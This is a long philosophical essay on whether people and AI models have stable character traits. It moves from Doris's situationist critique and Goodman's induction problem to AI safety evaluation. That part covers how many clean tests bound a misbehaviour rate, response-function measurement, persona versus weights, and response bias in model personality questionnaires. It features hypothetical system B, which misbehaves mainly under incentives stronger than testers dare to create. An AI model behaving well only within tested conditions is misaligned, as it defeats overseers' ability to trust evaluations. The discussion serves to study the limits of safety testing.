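The philosopher John Doris used this research to argue against broad traits in *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of his book *Lack of Character* (2002). He requires only that an honest person be markedly more likely than chance to act honestly across a wide range of relevant situations. Some of those situations must make honesty difficult, because almost everyone is honest when honesty is easy. Doris thinks systematic observation rarely reveals such consistency. He allows that people have "local" traits, which are stable but confined to narrow kinds of situation. Someone may always help in one situation but never in another that looks much the same.

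Doris sets aside the philosophical puzzles about masks. He says that in a case like the shy newcomer's, anyone who still calls her friendly has the burden of proof. This is a reasonable rule about evidence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) describes three of the experiments that Doris and his ally Gilbert Harman relied on:

- Alice Isen and Paula Levin left a dime in a public telephone for some callers to find. Of the 16 who found one, 14 then helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with 1 of the 25 who did not. Later researchers had trouble replicating this.
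- Bibb Latané and Judith Rodin let participants hear a crash and a woman's cries from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help. Only 7% did so when they were with a stranger who ignored the noise.
- In one of Stanley Milgram's experiments, 65% of participants obeyed instructions to give another person what they believed were electric shocks of up to 450 volts. When two authority figures gave conflicting orders at 150 volts, participants stopped there or one step later.

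None of these comparisons followed the same person from one situation to another. Imagine three people who would help the woman with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 when alone, and 0.12, 0.07 and 0.02, respectively, beside the indifferent stranger. Average helping falls from 70% to 7%, as in the experiment, but the three people rank in the same order in both situations. A situation can therefore have a large effect on behaviour without changing who is more likely to help than whom.

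Doris could reply that a probability of 0.12 doesn't amount to compassion, even if other people score lower. This seems right, because people usually expect more of a compassionate person. The experiments are evidence that few people meet that standard, but they don't show that people lack lasting differences from one another.

The results of these experiments are also consistent with people having lasting traits other than compassion. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver argued that fear of embarrassment explains much of what happened. A participant who stays in his chair may be worried about looking foolish in front of the stranger. If he has this worry in many situations, he has a broad trait, although not an admirable one.

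The results may also be less bleak outside the laboratory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an analysis of 219 security-camera recordings of public aggression in three countries, in which at least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of cases. But most bystanders did not help. On average, about 16 were present and fewer than 4 intervened.

### Whose classification of situations?

Another reply to Doris is that experimenters decide which situations count as similar, and their subjects may see those situations differently. Rachana Kamtekar argues that a person's conduct can look erratic to observers and still be consistent with her own values, goals and plans. A boy who will not copy from a book but lets a friend copy from him may be inconsistent about honesty but consistently loyal. Alston had similarly suggested that a trait concept may need to specify situations as the person perceives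 them. If someone fails to comply with a request because she never noticed it, that shouldn't count against her cooperativeness.

This is a fair criticism of how many studies grouped situations, but it can make consistency too easy to find, because almost any sequence of acts will look consistent under some description chosen afterwards. We can properly test for consistency if the boy tells us beforehand that he sees the two cases differently and we then predict how he will act in a third.

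Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright avoided part of the problem in a 1994 study. They observed 84 children at a summer camp for children with behaviour problems, for an average of 167 hours each over six weeks. They grouped situations by what someone had just done to the child, rather than by place, such as the cabin or the workshop. Another child might have teased or approached her, or an adult might have praised, warned or punished her.

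The researchers first adjusted for how the children as a group behaved in each situation, so each child's pattern showed how she departed from the average. They then compared her pattern on one set of occasions with her pattern on another. Random departures would have given an average correlation of about zero, but for verbal aggression it was about .47. Some children were reliably more aggressive than others when peers teased them, while some were reliably more aggressive when adults warned them.

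These results support the reply that people have stable profiles even when their behaviour varies greatly between situations. But Doris cites the same study as evidence for stable local traits, and a list of local traits is hard to distinguish from a profile. The remaining disagreement is about whether anything connects these traits. Mischel and Shoda thought each child's way of interpreting events connects them. For example, a child who expects hostility from adults might react badly to both warnings and praise. The correlation of .47 is not by itself evidence for this explanation over a collection of separate habits.

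### Behaviour in daily life

In three studies published in 2001, William Fleeson had people report several times a day, for two to three weeks, how they had recently been acting, for example how talkative or hardworking they had been. The typical person showed nearly every level of every trait in everyday life. Each person's average, however, was almost perfectly stable, and people also differed fairly consistently in how much their behaviour varied. In *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004), Fleeson concluded that critics of traits were right about momentary behaviour and defenders were right about long-run trends.

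Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher later combined 15 studies of this kind in a meta-analysis (2009). People's scores on personality questionnaires had correlations of .42 to .56 with their average reported behaviour, depending on the trait. These correlations are well above Mischel's .20 to .30, as we would expect from averaging many reports instead of measuring a single act.

There are two reasons for caution. First, participants described their own behaviour, and a woman who thinks of herself as outgoing may report outgoing behaviour more often than an observer would. Second, people's surroundings tend to stay much the same from week to week. Doris argues that this explains much of the regularity in their behaviour. A man may be talkative every week partly because he works in a bar. Hartshorne and May's tests are less open to this second objection because they put different children in the same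 situations.

Fleeson and Eranda Jayawickreme later developed a theory in which a trait has a descriptive part and an explanatory part. The descriptive part is the distribution of a person's states over time. In an example from *Against Reductivist Character Realism*, Emma's generosity fluctuates between medium and very high, while Ingrid's distribution is centred between low and medium. Ingrid may be more generous than Emma on some days, but Emma is more generous overall. The explanatory part consists of the goals, interpretations and other processes that produce the states.

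A distribution, like an average, leaves out which situations produced which states. A man who is lively at parties and silent at work could have the same distribution as a man who is the opposite, though their profiles differ.

### Three models of a test score

Researchers who turn such data into a trait score have to assume something about how the score relates to the behaviour. In a common-cause model, an underlying variable *T* produces each response:

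*xᵢ* = *aᵢT* + *eᵢ*

Here *xᵢ* is a person's result on test *i*, *aᵢ* is how strongly the trait *T* affects that result, and *eᵢ* is everything else that affects it. If the *e*'s are unrelated to *T* and to one another, and *T* and the results all have a variance of 1, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their *a*'s. Two tests with *a*'s of .48 would correlate at .23. This model matches the basis view.

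In a summed model, the score is a weighted total of the responses, like the average that made A and B look equally aggressive. Socioeconomic status is another example. Researchers may calculate it from income, education and occupation, and a pay rise increases a person's status without their status having caused the pay rise. The components need not correlate. This model matches the profile view, or at least the versions that treat a trait as a summary of a profile. Dropping a component changes what we are measuring, whereas in the common-cause model we only lose some evidence about the trait.

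In a network model, the responses affect one another. A man who goes to parties meets people, some of whom invite him to more parties, and he gradually finds it easier to talk to strangers. A child who lies about a broken window may have to lie again about where she was that afternoon. The behaviours go together even though no single property produces them all. This model doesn't fit either account of traits exactly. A profile theorist can say that the trait is the pattern of responses and that the links explain why it persists, while a basis theorist can say that the lasting links are the trait's basis.

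*Against Reductivist Character Realism* argues that a theorist's view of traits also affects which questions they put in a questionnaire. Someone who thinks gratitude consists of many narrow dispositions can start by collecting examples and grouping them. Someone who thinks gratitude produces those dispositions would first define gratitude, then work out which beliefs, desires and actions to expect from it. The two could still end up with much the same questionnaire.

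### Why a good fit does not reveal a common cause

Psychologists often support a common-cause model by showing that it fits the correlations between test items. With only three items, a good fit may not test the model at all, because the model has three adjustable parameters (the *a*'s) and only three correlations to match. It will fit perfectly whenever the correlations are positive and none of the resulting *a*'s exceeds 1.

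Having more items helps, but it does not rule out the rivals. Suppose nine behaviours all correlate with one another at .23. A common-cause model fits all 36 correlations exactly if every *a* is about .48. A network in which each behaviour has a weak direct link to every other also fits them exactly, if the links are strong enough for any two behaviours to correlate at about .09 when we hold the other seven constant. Nobody could tell from the correlations alone which model had produced them.

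Many small causes can also produce the correlations expected from one common cause, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out about intelligence tests in 1916. If behaviour depends on 100 unrelated beliefs and desires, and each test of honesty draws equally on a random 23 of them, any two tests will share about five on average (23% of 23 is 5.3). They will therefore correlate at about 5.3 / 23, which is again .23. A common-cause model would describe a large set of these tests fairly well, although no single belief or desire affects them all.

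A poor fit would not rule out a common cause either. Correlations of this kind measure differences between people. If everyone in a town were equally honest for the same underlying reason, *T* would not vary, and the remaining differences in their behaviour might be uncorrelated. Each person's honesty could still have led them to tell the truth.

The models make different predictions about interventions. If a teacher stops a child from copying by seating her alone, a common-cause model implies that her other dishonest habits will stay the same as long as *T* does, whereas a network model implies that they may weaken too. Researchers cannot tell which happens from one round of testing.

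### Alston's claim about consistency data

Alston thinks that data on consistency have little bearing on the choice between two kinds of trait concept, his T-concepts and the purposive-cognitive concepts of desire, belief and ability. He distinguishes three kinds of finding. If different measures of a trait disagree, this shows only that they cannot all be good measures. A child who often clings to adults but seldom asks them for reassurance may still be highly dependent, because the T-concept of dependency implies only that she frequently seeks support in some way. Low correlations across situations are more serious, since they can show that most people have no general trait such as aggressiveness.

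Even given this third sort of finding, we need not give up T-concepts, since we can try narrower ones. The finding is also not evidence against a boy's having a need for aggression, since he may hold back at home, where his parents would punish him.

The studies mostly support Alston. Hartshorne and May's correlations count against a broad T-concept of honesty, and the summer camp results suggest that narrower T-concepts would fit better. But a child who is aggressive only when other children tease her may have a simple habit, or she may want respect and believe that fighting back will win it. Greater consistency would not settle what explains the behaviour either. Alston imagines a man who tries to dominate people in every social situation. His behaviour would be equally consistent whether he always did it to reassure himself of his own worth, or sometimes did it for that reason and sometimes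 because he was afraid of what would happen if someone else were in control.

Repeated sampling of daily life is more informative when researchers ask about goals as well as behaviour. *Against Reductivist Character Realism* cites a 2012 study by Kira McCabe and Fleeson in which people's current goals predicted 50–75% of the variance in their personality states. A person might be outgoing at one moment because she wanted people to like her, and quiet an hour later because she wanted to finish some work. This finding supports purposive-cognitive concepts, although people reported both their goals and their behaviour, and some may have inferred the goal from what they had just done. Habits could explain some of the remaining variance. Alston's example is stroking one's beard between bursts of typing, which a person may do for no purpose.

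Alston could fairly reply that this is evidence about motivation, which he thought should decide the question, and not about consistency. He argued that even a perfectly stable frequency could not be a fundamental fact about a person, because something must explain why a sociable man starts a conversation on some occasions and not on others. Goals are a good candidate. But a profile theorist such as Schwitzgebel would treat having a goal as another pattern of dispositions to act, think and feel, while a basis theorist would look for whatever produces that pattern, so the question about traits arises again for goals.

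## What each account allows one to infer about untested situations

Suppose we learn that a sociable man starts conversations mainly because he wants people to like him. We may still want to know what he would do where nobody has watched him, such as in a hospital ward. His complete profile would include the answer, but nobody has ever observed a complete profile. We have only a record of what he did at parties and at work.

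In *The Passing of the Possible*, Nelson Goodman argues that the problem of going from cases where a disposition shows itself to cases where it doesn't is much like the old problem of going from past cases to future ones. Both involve going from a given set of cases to a wider set. An encyclopedia entry, *Goodman, Nelson (1906–1998)*, defines projection as any inference from examined cases to unexamined ones, whether or not those lie in the future.

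On the profile view, calling the man sociable already implies something about how he would behave in places like the ward, so we have to predict that behavior before we can be sure he has the trait. On the basis view, we can infer some underlying property from his record, and then infer from that property what he would do on the ward. The extra step helps only if we have evidence about the property besides his record, or know how such a property operates in places like hospitals.

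### Two systems with the same test results

Two hypothetical AI systems, A and B, face situations rated on a scale by the strength of the incentive to misbehave. At levels 0 to 5, each misbehaves in 2% of cases. Above level 5, A still misbehaves in 2% of cases, but B does so in 60%. Testers have one of these systems but don't know which. Their tests stop at level 5, perhaps because stronger incentives would be dangerous to create.

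They run 100 tests at each level from 0 to 5 and see 12 cases of misbehaviour in 600. To work out what this implies, they can use Bayes' rule:

odds of A to B after the tests = odds before × (probability of the results if it is A ÷ probability of the results if it is B)

The two probabilities are equal, so the odds do not change. If the testers began by thinking A three times as likely as B, they should still think so after 600 tests or a million. Their estimate of the rate at level 6 should be 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 60%, or 16.5%. A single test at level 6 would be more useful than all the others.

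| What the testers have observed | Odds of A to B | Estimated rate at level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 to 1 | 16.5% |
| 12 cases of misbehaviour in 600 tests at levels 0 to 5 | 3 to 1 | 16.5% |
| The same, then good behaviour in one test at level 6 | 7.35 to 1 | 8.9% |
| The same, then misbehaviour in one test at level 6 | 1 to 10 | 54.7% |

On the profile view, A and B have different traits, but this doesn't help the testers find out which system they have. The testers also need some basis for the original odds of 3 to 1, and if those odds are badly wrong, no number of tests at levels 0 to 5 will correct them.

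### What 300 clean tests establish

Passing every test supports a similarly limited conclusion. Suppose a system misbehaves with probability *q* in a situation drawn at random from some mix. It passes *n* independent tests drawn from that mix with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which is about 4.9% when *q* is 1% and *n* is 300. After 300 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on *q* is therefore about 1%.

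According to *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026), testers need at least ln(1/η)/ε independent samples to have a probability of at least 1 − η of encountering something that occurs in a proportion ε of cases. For example, they need 300 samples for a 95% chance of encountering something that occurs in 1% of cases.

The bound means that a system with a rate above 1% would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all the tests. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%, because that chance also depends on how likely we thought various rates were before testing.

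The tests also have to be independent. Suppose the testers write 30 scenarios and reword each one ten times, and the system always treats the ten versions alike. The 300 tests then give only 30 independent results, and the upper bound is about 9.5%.

Even with 300 independent tests, the bound applies only to the mix of situations the testers drew them from. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests rarely include snow, though a customer in a snowy region might drive in it on nearly every trip. A system that never misbehaves at level 5 or below, but misbehaves 60% of the time above level 5, would pass all 300 tests at the lower levels. If 10% of the situations it met in use were above level 5, it would misbehave in 6% of all situations, six times the bound.

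Testers can sometimes correct for a difference in the mix. If they ran 50 tests at each of the six levels, they could estimate the rate for any other mix of those levels. But each level would have only 50 tests, so the upper bound on its rate would be about 5.8%. They would have no tests at level 6 to reweight. Srivastava's theorems describe the worst case, so we can't use them to infer how often real systems behave like B.

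### Which regularities to project

Goodman showed that it is surprisingly hard to say what the simplest continuation of a set of results is. This makes it hard to reject B's profile as contrived on the grounds that we should expect the simplest continuation. Another encyclopedia entry, *Goodman, Nelson Henry*, sets out the rule we seem to rely on: if *n*% of the observed Fs are Gs, we may infer that *n*% of the remaining Fs are Gs. All the emeralds examined so far are green, so by this rule the remaining ones are green too.

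Now let "grue" apply to anything that someone examines before next New Year and finds to be green, and to anything else that is blue. All the emeralds examined so far are both green and grue. By the same rule, the remaining emeralds are grue, so those nobody examines before New Year are blue. The rule gives contradictory predictions unless we restrict the words it can use.

Whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words one starts with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not a good reason to exclude it. Someone who grew up using "grue" and a matching word, "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would have to mention the date to define "green". Goodman's solution was to favour entrenched words, meaning words that people have often used in projections before. "Honest" is well entrenched as a description of people, but we have much less experience of projecting it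 to AI systems.

B's profile also differs from "grue" because we have no reason to think that emeralds first examined after New Year will be a different colour, whereas a larger incentive often changes behaviour. A customs officer who refuses bribes up to $10,000 and accepts larger ones is believable, so we cannot dismiss B's profile as we dismiss the prediction of blue emeralds. Whether to project a regularity depends on what else we know about the thing it describes. A chemist will generalise from the melting point of one pure sample to that of other samples of the same substance, but will not do the same with its weight.

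### What a basis could add

Suppose the testers can examine how their system works. If it is A, they find that it refuses to misbehave because a process checks whether an action would harm someone, and that this process receives no information about the incentive. If it is B, they find that a process compares the incentive with a fixed reluctance of 5.5, and that the system usually misbehaves when the incentive is greater. In both systems, the 2% are random slips. The testers would then have good reason to expect A's process to work the same way at level 6 and B's to give a different result there, although the two systems have behaved alike in every test.

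Less complete knowledge would help too. Suppose 80% of systems like A have a certain internal feature, compared with 10% of systems like B. Finding this feature in a system would multiply the odds that it is like A by eight, from 3:1 to 24:1, and the estimated rate at level 6 would fall from 16.5% to 4.3%.

A profile theorist can also use this evidence about causes to work out what a trait's profile is. The basis view adds a reason to look for such evidence, because on that view facts about the causes are facts about the trait itself. But a basis theorist still has to know how the basis operates above level 5.

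One might object that she could have learned this only from tests. If the testers have studied one system at levels 0 to 5, they know only that a certain process accompanies good behaviour at those levels. A different process might produce the system's behaviour at level 6. The testers would still be projecting something beyond the tests, namely the connection between the system's inner workings and its behaviour rather than the behaviour itself.

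This is a good objection if the testers know nothing else about the process, but they may know of laws that cover the new case. The equation for the force between two charges has been reliable over a huge range of distances, so a physicist can apply it at a distance nobody has tried with this particular electron. For a computer program, reading the code is sometimes enough. If the incentive has no effect on anything a calculation uses, it cannot affect the result at any level. The testers would need to check for other routes by which it might influence behaviour, but they would not need to run a test at level 6.

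They may also know how other things of the same kind behave. Nobody has struck the glass on the shelf, but people have broken thousands like it. In *Induction and Natural Kinds*, Howard Sankey defends a strong version of this reply. He argues that induction is justified because the world contains natural kinds, whose members all have certain properties essentially. If conducting electricity is essential to copper, an untested piece of copper will conduct it too.

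Members of a kind do not share all their properties. In a 1903 lecture (FromThePage, *MS 473-474 (1903)*), Charles Peirce observed that colour often varies within a species but the number of principal bones does not. He also thought that we can generalise more safely about birds than about orchids, because birds are more alike. To generalise across AI systems of the same kind, we would need to know whether a tendency to resist incentives varies among them, as colour does within a species, or stays constant, as the number of bones does. Developers can alter how readily a model refuses requests without changing its architecture, so two models with the same architecture may differ in this respect.

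A sceptic could ask what justifies relying on laws and kinds. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, John Norton describes the general difficulty. If we justify a rule of induction by its past success, we argue in a circle, and if we justify it by another rule, we must justify that one too. But the same problem applies to the prediction that A will misbehave in 2% of cases at level 3 tomorrow. Anyone who accepts that prediction needs a more specific reason to reject one based on A's inner workings, such as that nobody had ever seen such a process operate under a strong incentive.

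### Measuring a disposition instead of a score

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, want testers to treat an AI system's capabilities and propensities as dispositions. A capability varies with the demands of a task, such as the number of steps in a calculation. A propensity varies with incentives, such as a user's claim that a harmful request is morally justified. In both cases, the aim is to estimate a response function:

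*p*(*v* | π, θ)

A response function gives the probability of a behaviour *v*, given the features π of the situation and the properties θ of the system. Testers keep the system the same and vary the situation. For systems A and B, *v* is misbehaviour and π is the incentive level. A's response function is flat at 0.02, while B's jumps to 0.6 when the incentive exceeds level 5.

Voudouris and colleagues divide the work into four steps:

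1. Specify which system the measurement is about, for example the model alone or the model together with its instructions and filters.
2. Form a hypothesis about which features of the situation influence the behaviour.
3. Define and measure those features in advance, without relying on how well the system performs.
4. Vary the features systematically, repeat the tests, and estimate the probability of the behaviour in each condition.

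To measure arithmetic, for example, testers might vary the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying, then report the largest number of steps at which the system was still reliable. To measure honesty under pressure, they might vary how urgent a request seems and whether anyone appears to be monitoring the conversation. But for this example, Voudouris and colleagues propose recording whether the system gives disallowed advice, which it could do without being dishonest.

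They contrast this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that usually yield one score. A system might score 62.5% on a benchmark of 12,500 competition problems, for example. They compare this to measuring the temperature of tea without a theory of heat. Suppose we dip several tubes of unknown liquid and a piece of chocolate into the tea, and we each put a hand in. If five of the eight indicators respond, we report a temperature of 62.5%. Hotter tea would tend to score higher, but a different set of indicators would give a different number, and we couldn't use the result to predict whether the tea would melt wax.

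They make a similar complaint about red-teaming, in which people search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour. Red-teaming can prove that a system sometimes fails, but it samples a small and unusual set of situations. They describe this limit fairly, although a single serious failure may be all a developer needs to know about before releasing a system.

Item response theory is a more sophisticated way of scoring tests. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability that a system succeeds on an item is:

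*p* = e^(ability − difficulty) / (1 + e^(ability − difficulty))

If a system's ability exceeds an item's difficulty by 1, for example, it has a 73% chance of success. Statisticians estimate abilities and difficulties together from a table of which systems passed which items. Voudouris and colleagues object that an item then counts as difficult only because many systems failed it. An item that needs a long chain of reasoning can have the same difficulty as one that needs an obscure fact. We also cannot say how difficult a new item will be before any system has tried it, but we would need to know this for a task too dangerous to run.

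They add that the estimates depend on which other systems took the test. When the Rasch model fits well, this is less of a problem than they suggest, because adding more systems should leave the gaps between the items' difficulties about the same. They accept that such models can be useful if an independent theory predicts which items will be difficult, as in some research on human memory.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues come closer to the third step by having a language model rate each item against a written rubric. They found that estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks. But the ratings can be uncertain too. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, one language model wrote items for particular ranges of a propensity, and another rated them without seeing those ranges. The intended and rated ranges matched exactly for only 30.5% of items, though both ends were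 within one level for 83.2%.

### From safe situations to dangerous ones

Voudouris and colleagues hope that response functions will let testers predict behaviour in situations they cannot create. For example, testers should not ask a system to design a biological weapon to see whether it does, but they could vary the relevant features across harmless tasks with a similar structure and extrapolate from the results.

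A response function can predict behavior in untested situations much better than an average can. Suppose a third system misbehaves in 1% of cases at level 0, and the odds that it misbehaves double with each level. The rate reaches about 24% at level 5, and extending the curve to level 6 gives a prediction of about 39%. The average over levels 0 to 5 is only 8.8%, so someone who saw only that figure would badly underestimate the danger at level 6.

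The prediction is correct only if the odds keep doubling. If we used the same method for B, we would extend a flat line and predict 2% at level 6, where the true rate is 60%.

Voudouris and colleagues insist that a disposition must have a causal basis, but they say that testers can measure dispositions without understanding the mechanism or studying a model's inner workings. This is right within the range of the tests. We can find out how much force breaks a certain type of glass without knowing any chemistry. Beyond that range, knowing that a causal basis exists is not enough, because A and B both have one. To predict what will happen at level 6, we need to know something about what that basis does there.

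Their second step, which they call hypothesising the causal basis, doesn't supply this knowledge. Its hypotheses are about which features of the situation matter, not about what in the system makes it respond to them.

They compare the method to estimating the tensile strength of a material without breaking it. But stretching a piece of steel under a light load reveals little about its strength, since most steels are about equally stiff and some are several times stronger than others. Engineers can estimate strength from other harmless tests, such as how far a hard ball dents the surface, and they trust these tests because people have broken many samples of similar steel. The analogy therefore supports inferring a system's behavior from other systems of its kind more than it supports extending that system's own curve.

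Still, we don't always need to know the mechanism. Newton had no mechanism for gravity, yet astronomers used his law, which had already succeeded for many other bodies, to predict the return of Halley's comet. Voudouris and colleagues also want theories that specify how each feature affects behaviour, and they acknowledge that AI research does not have them yet. With a well-tested theory of that kind, testers could reasonably extrapolate to level 6. Until then, the claim that some basis exists gives them no reason to prefer A to B.

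Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, doubts that we should require a causal basis for capabilities. Freiesleben thinks it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, and proposes that we define reasoning by its place in a network of relations to other capabilities and tasks. Such a network could support some predictions. If nearly all models that do well on one group of tasks also do well on another, we can predict a new model's results on the second group from its results on the first. But we can do this only if someone has tested other models on both groups. If no model has faced a certain kind of situation, we have no observed relation to rely on.

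### What a model can do if it tries

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) proposes that, roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A model tries to add two numbers, in this sense, if its output is best explained as being directed at adding them, which doesn't require the model to have a will.

They suggest a behavioural test for this. If a model answers 57 when we ask "What is 23 + 34?", its answer should change when we replace 23 with 24, but not when we ask for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead. A model instructed to answer 57 to every question would get the original sum right but fail the test.

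To find out whether a model has a capability, testers ask it many questions under several sets of background conditions, such as different styles of prompt. They discard the answers on which it was not trying and check whether the rest are reliably correct under at least one set of conditions. Success under one set is enough to show that the model has the capability. Failure under every set tested is weaker evidence that it lacks the capability, since a prompt nobody has thought of might bring it out.

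Voudouris and colleagues want to know how a model's success varies across the whole range of difficulty. Harding and Sharadin mainly want to know whether the model has a capability at all, and they leave its propensities largely open. Models A and B may be equally able to misbehave and differ only in what they try to do when the incentive is strong. Harding and Sharadin think that training a model on people's preferences usually leaves its capabilities intact but makes it try to do harmful things less often. They therefore suggest that testers who want to know what a model will do should also measure how often it tries.

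Their account is still relevant to extrapolation because it requires an explanation of success as well as a record of it. They imagine a man called Kevin who correctly sorts a collection of vases into Ming originals and forgeries. He might be an expert, or he might have seen these vases before and memorised the answers. His record supports different predictions about new vases depending on which explanation is true. If he only memorised the answers, an auctioneer could safely employ him as long as he never had to judge a new vase.

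In Kevin's case, we can find out by showing him vases he hasn't seen. We can't do the same with A and B if going above level 5 is too dangerous. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone will never fully settle which explanation of a model's output is best, and that testers may have to look inside the model and intervene on how it represents its task.

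## Behavioural evidence for stable traits in AI models

One trained model can serve as many different assistants, whereas a person remains the same person after changing employers. Testers who want to know whether an AI model's behaviour will carry over to new situations therefore have to decide whether that behaviour belongs to the weights, the deployed system with its instructions and filters, or the character the model plays.

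In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) had language models judge one another's responses to prompts, most of them questions from an online forum. For each pair of responses, a judge said which one better fitted a written list of values. The judges did not know which models had written the responses, and those models did not know what was on the list. Chang and colleagues turned the judgments into scores for the models, giving more weight to judges that scored well themselves.

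One of the lists described a loving assistant. Without special instructions, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, scored 1426, the lowest of six entrants. With the list in its prompt, it scored 1579, the highest. Under the scoring formula, the judges would choose its response as the best of the six about 11% of the time without the list and 26% with it.

Someone who tested the model only without the prompt would call it the least loving of the group, and someone who tested it only with the prompt would call it the most loving. Both could be right. If the trait belongs to the weights, the prompt is part of the situation, and the two scores describe different parts of one profile. If the trait belongs to the deployed system, the prompt is part of that system, and the scores describe two systems with different traits. A company that buys the prompted system can rely on the higher score only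 as long as nobody changes the prompt.

We also can't tell from a score where a trait comes from. A third version of Llama, trained further on the same list, scored 1573 without the prompt. By this test it was about as loving as the prompted version, although only the prompted version would lose the trait if its page of instructions were deleted.

### Seventeen characters on one model

Brennan and Cheong (2026), in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, describe 17 characters that share the same model, tools, memory settings and interface, and differ only in their written descriptions. They asked a sceptical character and a warm, earnest one what to do about a coworker who keeps taking credit for the user's work. Both recommended a calm, direct conversation and suggested nearly the same words for it. The sceptical character also told the user to distinguish a careless coworker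 from a malicious one, and to collect evidence before going to a manager.

A user who talked to both characters would probably call one suspicious and the other trusting, although most of their advice was the same. If that pattern is common, we should attribute the tone to the character and much of the advice to the underlying model. But the evidence is slight, because Brennan and Cheong ran each prompt only once per character and so cannot separate the effect of a character from random variation in the same character's answers. They present the comparison as an illustration and plan to repeat it with several runs of each prompt.

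They also report an accident with a different system, a research assistant with six personas (instructions about what role to play). After the system moved to a new development environment, three of the six were missing, and three others, apparently generated by an AI coding assistant, had replaced them. Tests of the original six would have given a user no information about the replacements, even if the underlying weights had not changed. A deployed system can therefore fail to be stable over time without anyone deciding to change it.

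### Dividing a trait between model and persona

Chang and colleagues tried to measure how much of a trait persists when the persona changes. They took five models (Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek v3) and gave each of them five personas: neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate. They then scored all 25 combinations for kindness and divided the variance in the scores into two parts:

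Var(*T*) = Var[E(*T* | *m*)] + E[Var(*T* | *m*)]

Here *T* is a score and *m* is the model. The first part, 21% of the total, measures how far the five models differ in their average scores. The second, 79% of the total, measures how much a single model's score varies across personas, averaged over the models. Chang and colleagues attribute the first part to the model and the second to the persona, and conclude that models have dispositions that persist across prompts.

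The 21% is some evidence for this conclusion, because the five averages would have been close together if the choice of model made little difference. But the 79% includes any effects that depend on the combination of model and persona, as well as the effect of the persona alone. Suppose model A scores 1 with a neutral persona and 3 with an empathetic one, while model B scores 3 and 1. Both models average 2, so the formula attributes all of the variance to the persona. Yet both personas also average 2, and predicting any of the four scores requires knowing both the model and the persona.

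The split also depends on which personas the researchers chose. If the effects were additive and the personas had differed by half as much, their variance would have been a quarter as large, and the model's share would have been 21 / (21 + 19.75), or about 52%. Including a cruel persona would probably have lowered the model's share below 21%. The 21% figure therefore describes these five models with these five personas, much as an aggressiveness score of 0.4 described one person in one mix of situations. It supports modest stability across situations, provided that the trait belongs to the weights and we count personas as situations.

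### Telling a trait from a way of filling in forms

Many researchers have looked for traits in AI models by giving them personality questionnaires written for people. A respondent who tends to agree with every statement will look consistent whatever the questionnaire measures. Psychologists guard against this by including reverse-keyed items, on which agreement counts against the trait. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is a forward item and "I keep my cool" is a reverse one.

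Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use such items to separate a trait from a response bias. Their model of an answer is:

*x* = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + *ε*

The midpoint of the scale is *m*, the respondent's trait is *θ*, and *k* is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse one. The response bias *b* pushes every answer in the same direction whatever the item says, and *ε* is noise. If *F* and *R* are the respondent's average answers to forward and reverse items, the estimates are:

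trait = *m* + (*F* − *R*) / 2

bias = (*F* + *R*) / 2 − *m*

The following example uses a scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3.

| Respondent | Forward items | Reverse items | Estimated trait | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who worries a lot | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Something that favours high numbers | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |

With forward items alone, both respondents would score 4 and look equally neurotic.

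The same reasoning applies to a group of respondents. If they differ mainly in the trait, those who score high on forward items will score low on reverse items, and the correlation *ρ* between respondents' forward and reverse averages will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, *ρ* will be positive. Under the model, bias accounts for (1 + *ρ*) / 2 of the lasting variation between respondents.

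Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item questionnaire to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. For neuroticism, the correlation was −.82 among the people and +.68 among the models, so bias accounted for about 9% of the variation among the people and 84% among the models. Across all five personality traits in the questionnaire, bias accounted for 9–16% of the variation for people and 81–90% for models.

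They then examined 29 instruments, including behavioural tasks such as choosing between lotteries. The models' answers to different items agreed closely when nearly all the items were scored in the same direction, but hardly at all when forward and reverse items were balanced. The correlation between an instrument's share of reverse items and its apparent consistency was −.95 for models and only −.41 for people. In human studies, a reliable total score at least suggests that the items have something in common, but for the models this was mostly the answer format.

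These results undermine many published personality profiles of AI models, but they do not show that models have no traits. A trait that all the models shared equally would not show up in the differences between them. Shared traits probably do not fully explain the results, though, because the trait estimates cluster around the midpoint, where they would fall if a respondent ignored the content of the items. Five of the 56 models answered every item with the same number.

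The bias is also a kind of disposition. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias kept roughly the same direction and size within one type of instrument, but was less consistent across types. A profile theorist could call this a narrow trait, a tendency to favour one end of a scale, but it doesn't show whether a model is reckless.

The ten proprietary models, which were generally the most capable, had on average about half as much bias as the open-weight ones, but still more than twice as much as the average person. Meyer and colleagues add that statements such as "I like to go to parties" may not make sense for a language model, so a questionnaire written for models might do better.

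### What models say about themselves and what they do

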